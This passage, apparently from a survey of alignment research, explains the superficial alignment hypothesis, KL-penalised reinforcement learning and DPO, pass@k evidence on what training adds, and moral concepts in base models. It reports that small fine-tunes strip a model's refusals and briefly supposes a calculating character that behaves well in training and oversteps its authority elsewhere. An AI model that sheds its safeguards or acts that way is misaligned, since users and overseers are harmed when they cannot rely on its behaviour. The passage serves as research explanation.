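Even so, the harm rates help show how often base models behave safely, which earlier experiments left unclear because they gave only an average safety grade. For about a third of the requests, the 7B base model's answer was not fully harmful. Some of those answers may have been rambling or useless rather than principled, but safe behaviour of a sort was not extremely rare. Fine-tuning this model on the LIMA examples raised its rate of fully harmful answers from 66 to 84 per cent, presumably because it got better at answering whatever it was asked.

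### Turning adaptation into a program

Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis are hard to compare when one uses a thousand training examples, another a new output layer and another a three-example prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put all three methods on one scale by asking how many bits of instructions a model needs to do a task well.

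They define a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores an output for a given input. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task, score_T(*P*), is its average over inputs drawn with those probabilities. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

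C(T_δ) = min { len(*P*) : score_T(*P*) ≥ δ }

Without a language model to call on, a program that solves 90 per cent of word problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to include the means to understand English. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(*P*) : score_T(*P*_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model holds about the task. A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most *b* bits gets it to score δ (that is, if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ *b*). The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for a fairly small *b* and a fairly high δ, a pretrained model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to many useful tasks that are complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose *b* and δ, so they plot the best score they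 can reach at each program length.

This resolves part of the dispute over the power law. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that performance saturates quickly, and found that it does not. A definition that includes δ allows for a model that is easy to bring to 70 per cent and very hard to bring to 95, with both results on the same curve.

To measure lengths in practice, the researchers treat a program as a Python script together with any data the script loads. Standard software libraries cost nothing. Each familiar way of adapting a model then becomes a program:

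- For fine-tuning on examples, the program contains compressed examples and a short script that unpacks them, trains the model on them and runs the result.
- For an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained alongside the frozen model, the program contains those weights, at 16 bits each in the simplest case.
- For prompting, the program contains a compressed prompt and a script that puts it in front of every question.

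The compression uses the model itself. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability *p*, storing that token takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text to which the model already gives a high probability therefore takes very few bits to store.

### What 4,358 bits can do

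Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B) solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. Pretraining data for models like these runs to terabytes.

The script for running a model with a prompt is a fixed overhead of 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as the shortest programs in the study generally do, the prompt itself takes up only about 650 bits, too few to have taught arithmetic to a model that lacked it.

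Further gains required much longer programs. A program of roughly 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, reached 78.4 per cent, a gain of six points for some 275 times the length. Still longer programs did not improve the score substantially. Translation also improved sharply with a short program, as 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. All three models required more than ten million bits to reach their best performance at following checkable instructions, such as writing only in lower case.

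Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on subsets of the data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Training only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. Changes to a layer near the output can still take many numbers to describe, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call only those changes superficial. Their results undercut Chen and colleagues' conclusion that mathematics needs deep knowledge from alignment, because short prompts recover much of the mathematics that training only the output layer misses.

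Program length doesn't measure the effort of finding the program. In an extreme case, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer, to train just 13 numbers that adjust the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Those numbers occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), and with them the model solved 91 per cent of GSM8K problems. But training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each, and so used 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. The search discarded nearly all of that information, which is why the finished change is so small.

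This result is also somewhat weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They give the model's starting score as 76 per cent in one place, but as 88.2 per cent in a table that takes its baselines from other researchers. The higher figure would leave a gain of only a few points. When they used SFT instead of reinforcement learning, a 13-parameter update reached 83 per cent, and matching the reinforcement-learning results took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues suspect that SFT makes a model store every detail of its examples, relevant or not, whereas a reward helps separate the relevant details from the rest. If they are right, the size of the update needed depends on the training method as well as on what the model already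 knew.

### What each stage of training contributes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also drew their curves for models at different stages of training. The best program they found for Olmo3 7B solved 1.1 per cent of GSM8K problems with randomly initialised weights and 67.6 per cent after pretraining. Pretraining had therefore made strong performance possible, but achieving it could still take a very long program. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits, and SmolLM3 stopped improving only at 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of the model itself.

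After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to either model. Post-training had in effect already achieved what the long programs did before. The researchers interpret this as a precise sense in which post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

The test supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis. A little information is often enough for good performance, but not for the best performance. A model that needs gigabytes of instructions to reach its peak needs more than information about which format to use. Post-training also raised the peak, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent for SmolLM3. Either post-training taught the model something, or the researchers' methods of adapting the pretrained model missed better programs.

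They can't exclude the second explanation, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Every length they report is an upper bound. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so they can't measure how much information a model holds about a task. Their main results cover only three tasks.

The paper acknowledges another problem with the comparison between stages. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which alone could explain part of the sharp drop in program length. The paper uses two other tasks to separate out this effect but gives no figures for them in the text. The comparison may also credit post-training with the effects of earlier training, because the paper generally counts only the first stage as pretraining, and SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2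 trillion tokens of text between that stage and post-training.

### Cheap to specify, but already held?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues speak of "adapting" a model instead of aligning it, to avoid confusion with work on AI safety, and none of their tasks involves values. Applying their measure to values requires care even in choosing the task. Suppose a task consists of questions about immigration, and an answer scores 1 if it supports immigration. A one-line program that always prints "I support it" would get full marks without any language model. Likewise, a program that always prints a refusal could pass a safety test made up entirely of harmful requests. Such tasks are simple even without a model, so being able to adapt a model to them with a short program is no evidence for the hypothesis.

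A better task would require well-argued replies in favour of immigration, each fitted to its question. No short program could do that alone, but a base model with a short prompt probably could. But the prompt for arguing against immigration would differ by only a word or so. If a base model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to one task, it will usually be adaptable to the other at almost the same *b*, even though it can't hold both positions as its own.

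This problem is smaller for capabilities. Nearly every answer to a hard sum is wrong, and telling a model to get the sum right helps little if it can't calculate. When 4,358 bits are enough to get mostly correct answers from a model, the ability must have come from the weights. When a short prompt gets a model to argue for a policy, the ability to argue also came from the weights, but the choice of side came from the prompt.

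Donoway and colleagues make the same point with a simplified learner. It begins with *m* equally likely rules, and one well-chosen example can eliminate all but one of them. That removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty, or ten bits for 1,024 rules. If the rules are 1,024 characters that a base model might portray, it takes ten bits to pick out any one of them, whether the kindest or the cruellest.

A short program also does not mean that the behaviour was likely beforehand. A behaviour that the base model produces one time in a hundred takes about seven bits to single out, and one that it produces one time in a million takes about twenty. Because of the way the compression works, a 650-bit prompt is a text that the model would write by itself about once in 10^196 attempts. Other prompts might work equally well, so this figure is not the probability of the behaviour. But eliciting, in the sense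 used here, requires appreciable probability, and a few hundred bits, though tiny next to terabytes of training data, can single out behaviour that is far less likely than that.

Researchers can still use parts of the measure to study a model's defaults. The score with an empty prompt shows what the model does when nobody specifies a value, provided that the layout casts it as an assistant. The difference in program length between a value and its opposite would also be informative. If a base model supported immigration in 40 per cent of its answers and opposed it in 10 per cent, singling out a supportive answer would take two bits fewer than singling out an opposing one. One character of Python normally takes eight bits, so a program-length estimate could miss a lean that matters a great deal to users. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure any pair of tasks with opposite values.

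Opposite behaviours have come closest to a direct comparison in safety research, where small changes were enough to produce both. Chen and colleagues made Llama-2-7B safe by changing its output layer. They also fine-tuned the safe chat version on a small dataset known to weaken safeguards, which raised its rate of fully harmful answers from 0 to 96 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 46 per cent, so the model had lost its refusals but kept its knowledge. They then applied a version of their extracted adjustment that works on the model's output scores, and the harmful rate fell to 8 per cent with no new training. The same adjustment, extracted from the 7B models, also reduced the 13B base model's harmful rate from 80 per cent to zero.

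If safety is the most superficial part of alignment, it takes very little information to elicit it or to remove it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge the risk of removal before a developer releases a model's weights, by estimating how much shorter the shortest program for a dangerous task becomes with access to those weights. A model that refuses by default could still do badly on that test, since a few bits of added program might be enough to make it comply.

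## What does training on feedback do to the model it starts from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so the outcome depends on what the model was already likely to write. A short formula describes this dependence.

### The best model for a given reward

Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives to response *y*, π(*y*) the probability under the model in training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

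J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalised.

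Without the KL penalty, the best model would give all its probability to the single response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the best model takes three steps to derive, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof with β written out. First, combine the two terms under one sum:

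J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. The second step is to divide them by their total, Z, which gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Third, substitute this back into the objective:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_opt)

Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so training can't change it. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best model.

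The optimum therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

### Good and bad responses in odds

Suppose every response to a prompt is either good or bad, and the good ones all score higher by the same gap. Dividing the total for good responses by the total for bad ones cancels Z:

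new odds of good = old odds of good × e^(gap/β)

Under the rule developers use to fit reward models, a gap of 1 means raters prefer the good response in 73 per cent of comparisons. When β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of good behaviour by e², or 7.39. The table gives the resulting probability for this gap and three values of β.

| Starting probability of good behaviour | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
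|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, raters reward the good response | 80% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1%, raters reward the good response | 2.7% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million, raters reward the good response | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
| 99%, raters reward the bad response | 97% | 93% | 0.4% |

In the last row, raters consistently reward the wrong response. At β = 0.5, this lowers good behaviour only from 99 to 93 per cent, but at β = 0.1 the same feedback nearly eliminates it. Good and bad behaviour become equally likely at a β of about 0.22. The pretraining prior, as far as the reference model preserves it, therefore protects against bad feedback only while optimisation is weak.

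The change is so abrupt because β divides the reward inside an exponent. A 73 per cent majority is odds of 2.7 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β, which squares them at β = 0.5 and takes them to the tenth power at β = 0.1. Scattered mistakes by raters only shrink the gap in reward, but a mistake that most raters share reverses it.

The calculation is the same whether a behaviour's starting probability is 60 per cent or one in a million. Eliciting and instilling differ in it only by that probability and by how much optimisation it takes to make the behaviour the default.

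### Feedback as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, e^(*r*/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimum is the posterior, the revised belief. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. If β is 1, a text with a 90 per cent chance of being inoffensive has its weight multiplied by 0.9, and a text with a 10 per cent chance by 0.1. The optimum is then the model's original distribution, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

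On this interpretation, β determines how far to trust the raters. Setting it to 0.1 has the same effect as counting each judgement as if ten independent raters had made it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty makes the update treat the observation as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest.

The Bayesian view also implies that rewarding one trait leaves another unchanged unless the two are correlated in the reference model. Suppose the reference model supports immigration four times as often as it opposes it, and raters reward only friendliness. If the same share of answers on each side is friendly, the ratio stays at four to one. But if half of the supportive answers are friendly and only a quarter of the opposing ones are, a strong reward for friendliness raises the ratio to eight to one, even though no rater judged the answers' views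 on immigration.

The prior in this account is the reference model, which has usually been through SFT. Feedback may therefore select a behaviour that SFT introduced, so the formula alone can't show that a selected value came from pretraining.

### The same optimum without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by turning the formula round. If a model is optimal for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

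r(y) = β log [π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, and a rater's choice depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)])

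where σ is the function that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. DPO adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this equation. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have more influence on the update.

In the worked example, raters prefer the good response 73 per cent of the time and β is 0.5. The DPO loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the odds of a good response by 7.39, the same factor as in reinforcement learning. Because both methods have the same ideal result, a reweighted reference model, DPO's different procedure does not by itself make it more likely than reinforcement learning to create values.

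### Where practice departs from the formula

Real training samples a finite number of responses, and reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the model never samples. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 2.2 per cent. But a run that samples 100,000 responses at the original probability has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing it even once.

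The formula also treats each response as if training could adjust it separately. In a network, all responses depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others, including answers to different prompts. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training can only approximate it.

DPO has a further problem when its preference pairs come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting pairs from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets. If the model that produced the data is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. Even then, the loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so a model can lower it by making the preferred response less likely, provided the rejected response's probability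 falls by a larger factor. The freed probability then goes to responses that no rater has judged. And if every comparison favours the same kind of response, the loss keeps falling as the odds of that kind over the alternative grow, so β no longer sets a stopping point.

Many developers use a very small KL penalty or none. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a right answer by e^1000, or about 10^434. At that level, the length of training limits the change. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, stopping training once the model has moved a set distance often has much the same effect as an explicit penalty. The paper cites a finding that explicit penalties raise the reward model's score at the same KL distance, but don't produce more of what people want.

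Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of RLHF more to the KL penalty than to maximizing reward. Developers have since trained useful reasoning models without a KL penalty, which weakens that claim. But the outputs of those models often become less varied, a milder form of the collapse that Korbak and colleagues described.

Repeated rounds of training can also undo the protection of a strong penalty. Suppose developers use the model from each round as the reference model for the next, and raters always score the wrong response 1 point higher than the right one. With β at 0.5, good behaviour falls from 99 per cent to 93 per cent after one round, 64 after two, 20 after three and 3 after four. After five rounds it is at 0.4 per cent, the same as after a single round with β at 0.1.

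### Counting attempts to test for new abilities

Mathematics and coding allow a clearer test of whether reinforcement learning selects existing abilities or creates new ones, because a program can mark answers without human raters. Researchers usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With a large *k*, the measure includes problems that the model solves only rarely.

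According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large *k* close to or below the base model's, it has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already find. The paper considers the model's abilities to have expanded if the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts.

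Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the first pattern. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

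Lucky guesses could explain some successes at large *k*, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. Coding tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. At the formula's optimum, the chance of a right answer rises on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves, so pass@k should rise or stay level at every *k*. The trained model's loss of rare solutions must therefore come from how training is done in practice, such as with limited sampling and shared weights. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't help, as it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. More random sampling from the trained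 model recovered only a little of the loss.

Training also stopped far short of the optimum. In one run without a KL term, pass@1 on the training problems rose only from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, whereas an optimal model would always have given the right answer to any problem it could solve.

A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports selection. It used 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and was right in about 24 per cent of single attempts. The paper also reports that longer training brought a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from formatting.

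### Choices the base model seldom makes

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They found that the base model gave these solutions about as much probability per token as it gave its own more typical ones. However, they checked only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a few improbable tokens.

Such choices can make a large difference. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving nine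 tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

They also tried making the base model's most probable responses even more probable, without any reward. This raised scores by two to four percentage points on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, then, the base model's probabilities were a poor guide to which choices lead to right answers, and the reward supplied that information. Reinforcement learning may still have been selecting among responses the base model could write, but it did more than strengthen the model's defaults.

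A controlled experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, shows how much selection alone can do. They used SFT to teach a small Qwen model arithmetic with scrambled number symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest working backwards. They trained one copy of the model on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and a third on both, assigned at random. All three solved about 80 per cent of short problems.

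The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only copy at about 50. The mixed copy reached at least 95 per cent, mostly because it learned to match the method to the problem. It learned this from the reward, since supervised fine-tuning had assigned the methods at random, but none of the copies developed a new method.

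### When training goes beyond the base model

Some experiments do find expansion. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a one-billion-parameter model at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2 to 18 per cent. When they skipped SFT, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When it followed SFT, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell, and they conclude that SFT causes the narrowing.

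This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who found that base models often pulled ahead only after more than 32 attempts. Their mathematics models had also skipped SFT, so SFT can't be the only cause of narrowing. Bansal and colleagues' reported results exclude the early runs that failed to improve. Their other findings again suggest that pretraining matters. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

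New combinations of known skills offer better evidence that training can create abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, it passed every test on 60 to 70 per cent of tasks that combined them in unfamiliar ways, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the tasks that required a qualitatively different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to the fact that a programmer can combine skills by merging two modules, without a new line of reasoning.

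The result also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two models given the same reinforcement learning. One had learned the component skills, and its trained version outperformed its earlier version even when both were allowed many attempts, which suggests that it had gained new abilities. The other had already memorised the combined task during SFT, and its earlier version matched the trained one within 32 attempts.

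*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that researchers must measure the starting model before they can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, the difficulty is reaching a first success. If it lacks a component skill, it probably needs other training first.

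To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, such as moving the first digit to the end. Each model performed both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After the same reinforcement learning, two models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48 per cent. According to the training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000 attempts.

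By the definitions used here, reinforcement learning instilled this behaviour, because the behaviour was very improbable at the start. But it did so by selecting and building on a few accidental successes. The two models with no recorded successes on the test problems did not improve, which shows how much the process depends on reaching those first successes.

SFT can help a model solve problems that it doesn't solve by itself. On string problems in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. A supervised warm-up raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50. Yue and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions raised pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts they tested. SFT on the right material may therefore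 add more new reasoning ability than reinforcement learning does, contrary to the idea that SFT teaches only format.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and from models with at most a few billion parameters. Training larger models for longer may produce successes that these experiments missed. Still, nearly all the gains built on full solutions or component skills that the model already had.

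### From right answers to good values

Training on feedback rarely has to wait for a base model to express a preferred value for the first time, as it more often does for a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. A base model can already take either side on immigration, for example, so if raters consistently prefer one stance, reinforcement learning can make it the default without creating a new ability. If preferred and rejected responses express similar values, the formula predicts little change, and Bhatia and colleagues found little change with standard preference data.

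If a model's answers vary independently, making them consistent takes stronger optimisation. In the earlier example, the model supports immigration in 40 per cent of its answers. If raters favour support by a gap of 1, training with β at 0.5 raises that to 83 per cent, but the chance that fifty answers in a row are all supportive is only about 1 in 10,000. Lowering β to 0.1, which makes the optimisation stronger, raises that chance to over 99 per cent. If the model instead picks one author for the whole transcript, and the same update applies to that choice, 83 per cent of transcripts are supportive throughout even with β at 0.5.

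An assistant that gives one harmful answer in 256 attempts may be unfit for release, even though one right answer in 256 is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. The training optimum never reduces the probability of a possible response to zero. If a harmful behaviour starts at 40 per cent and raters oppose it by a reward gap of 1, training with β at 0.1 still leaves it in about 30 of every million responses. Korbak and colleagues describe an alternative target that gives forbidden outputs, such as curse words, a probability of exactly zero. This requires a rule that recognises every forbidden output, which is much harder to write for cruelty or deceit than for curse words.

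Raters can judge only the behaviour they see. If an honest character and a calculating one would give the same answers to every training prompt, they earn the same rewards, and the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. The two may still act differently in situations that training didn't cover. If a finished model oversteps its authority in such a situation, the misstep alone doesn't show whether training created that behaviour or selected it from those the base model already had. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the base model behaved that way when prompted to act as an assistant.

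## What values does a model have before it is fine-tuned?

Preference training multiplies the odds a model already gives to each kind of behaviour, so the result depends on those starting odds. The odds are hard to measure for values. Researchers have looked for moral concepts in the internal activity of base models and tested whether those models can judge conduct as people do. They have also studied which characters models take on when fine-tuning goes wrong.

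### Moral concepts in base models

In psychology, moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong by several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these five concerns in seven base models and in the instruction-tuned version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

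The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set about breaches of ordinary social convention. When a model reads a scenario, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, *h*. For loyalty, say, they averaged *h* at the last token over all the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average over the comparison scenarios:

v = mean of h (loyalty) − mean of h (comparison)

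The vector *v*, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. The loyalty score of a new text is *v*·*h*, where *h* is the model's internal activity as it processes the text. The score is high when the text moves the activity in the direction of *v*. The researchers calculated this score for Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation.

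In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the scores separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts. The separation was often modest, and in the weakest cases a labelled post outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The researchers took each result from the layer with the greatest separation, which makes weak results look stronger. Separation was generally clearest for authority and weakest for loyalty.

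Post-training changed these directions differently in each model family. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored below the social-convention baseline in a third of the layers, so the direction pointed the wrong way there. After post-training, this happened in only 4 per cent of layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires a moral structure that pretraining has already built.

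The directions also affect a model's answers. Adding *v* to a model's activity shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire towards that foundation, and subtracting *v* shifted them away. The shift grew steadily with the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to these changes and made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive.

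This is good evidence that base models represent moral concerns and can express each one more or less strongly. It doesn't show how strongly a model expresses a concern such as loyalty when nobody intervenes.

### Moral judgements without human labels

A harder test is whether a base model can judge conduct as people do without seeing any human judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, researchers tried this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM searches for the set of answers that a base model finds most coherent as a whole:

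1. Collect unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", each of which the model can label true or false.
2. Label a few of them at random.
3. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and have the base model propose a label after reading the other labelled claims.
4. Check for contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A, and replace them with consistent labels.
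5. Score the whole set. Keep the change if the score rises, and occasionally keep it even if the score falls, so that the search can recover from bad early guesses.
6. Repeat until the claims have labels, then fine-tune the base model on them.

The score has a penalty for contradictions and a reward for mutual predictability, which is the sum, over all claims, of

log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims)

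A set of labels therefore scores well when the model could have guessed each label from the others.

The researchers ran ICM on four base models with 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' judgements about everyday conduct. For every model, at least 81 per cent of ICM's labels matched the human ones. When the researchers asked the base models directly, Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75 per cent. ICM also beat the chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples. Fine-tuning on the ICM labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

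On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, the gains varied a good deal.

| Model and type of question | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense morality | 67% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, utilitarian comparison | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, utilitarian comparison | 49% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, utilitarian comparison | 76% | 82% |

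ICM shows the model many labelled claims before each new one, which also teaches it the format of the task, so some of the improvement may have little to do with morality. But ICM uses no human labels, so the knowledge behind the final accuracy must have come from pretraining. The model may have memorised some of the answers, since ETHICS takes some cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and the pretraining data may include those threads.

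Someone can also know what people condemn without caring about it, as a successful con man does. ICM's check for contradictions can't distinguish knowing from caring, because a set with every label reversed could be just as consistent. ICM then chooses whichever set is more predictable to the base model, so it shows which moral judgements the model predicts a typical writer would make. Those predictions are closer to a default than a direction in the model's activity is, but they don't show how the model would act.

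The same researchers tested for social bias with statements that a particular group has a human right, such as women having the right to equal pay. The base models gave the wrong answer 12 per cent of the time, the chat models 10 per cent and ICM 4 per cent. Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions of an unjust world. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, all the models made far fewer errors.

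### Why opinion surveys fail on base models

Researchers often measure a finished model's opinions with multiple-choice surveys. Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) that this doesn't work on base models. They used American opinion-survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each question, they recorded the option whose number the model gave the highest probability.

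Liu and colleagues tested three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and all three chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set. If the first option is the one most Democrats choose, such a model appears to favour Democratic views, and reversing the order would presumably make it appear to favour Republican ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't interpret these answers as values, and left them out of their analysis.

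The researchers instead began every experiment with SFT, because it teaches a model to reply with the number of an option. The training answers must express opinions, so in most experiments the researchers used equal numbers of answers from the two groups. Afterwards, most of the models agreed about equally with both groups. This gives a fair starting point for studying later training, but it may also remove any leaning the base model had.

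Open-ended questions avoid numbered options, but the prompt still suggests who is speaking. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their questions, which could precede an answer from almost anyone. The fuller method uses fourteen sample conversations, which suggest that the speaker is a polite and helpful assistant. A base model might support immigration at different rates under these two prompts, and neither rate would be its "real" opinion. The assistant's rate is more useful for predicting the effect of fine-tuning, because developers go on to train that speaker.

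### One network, many characters

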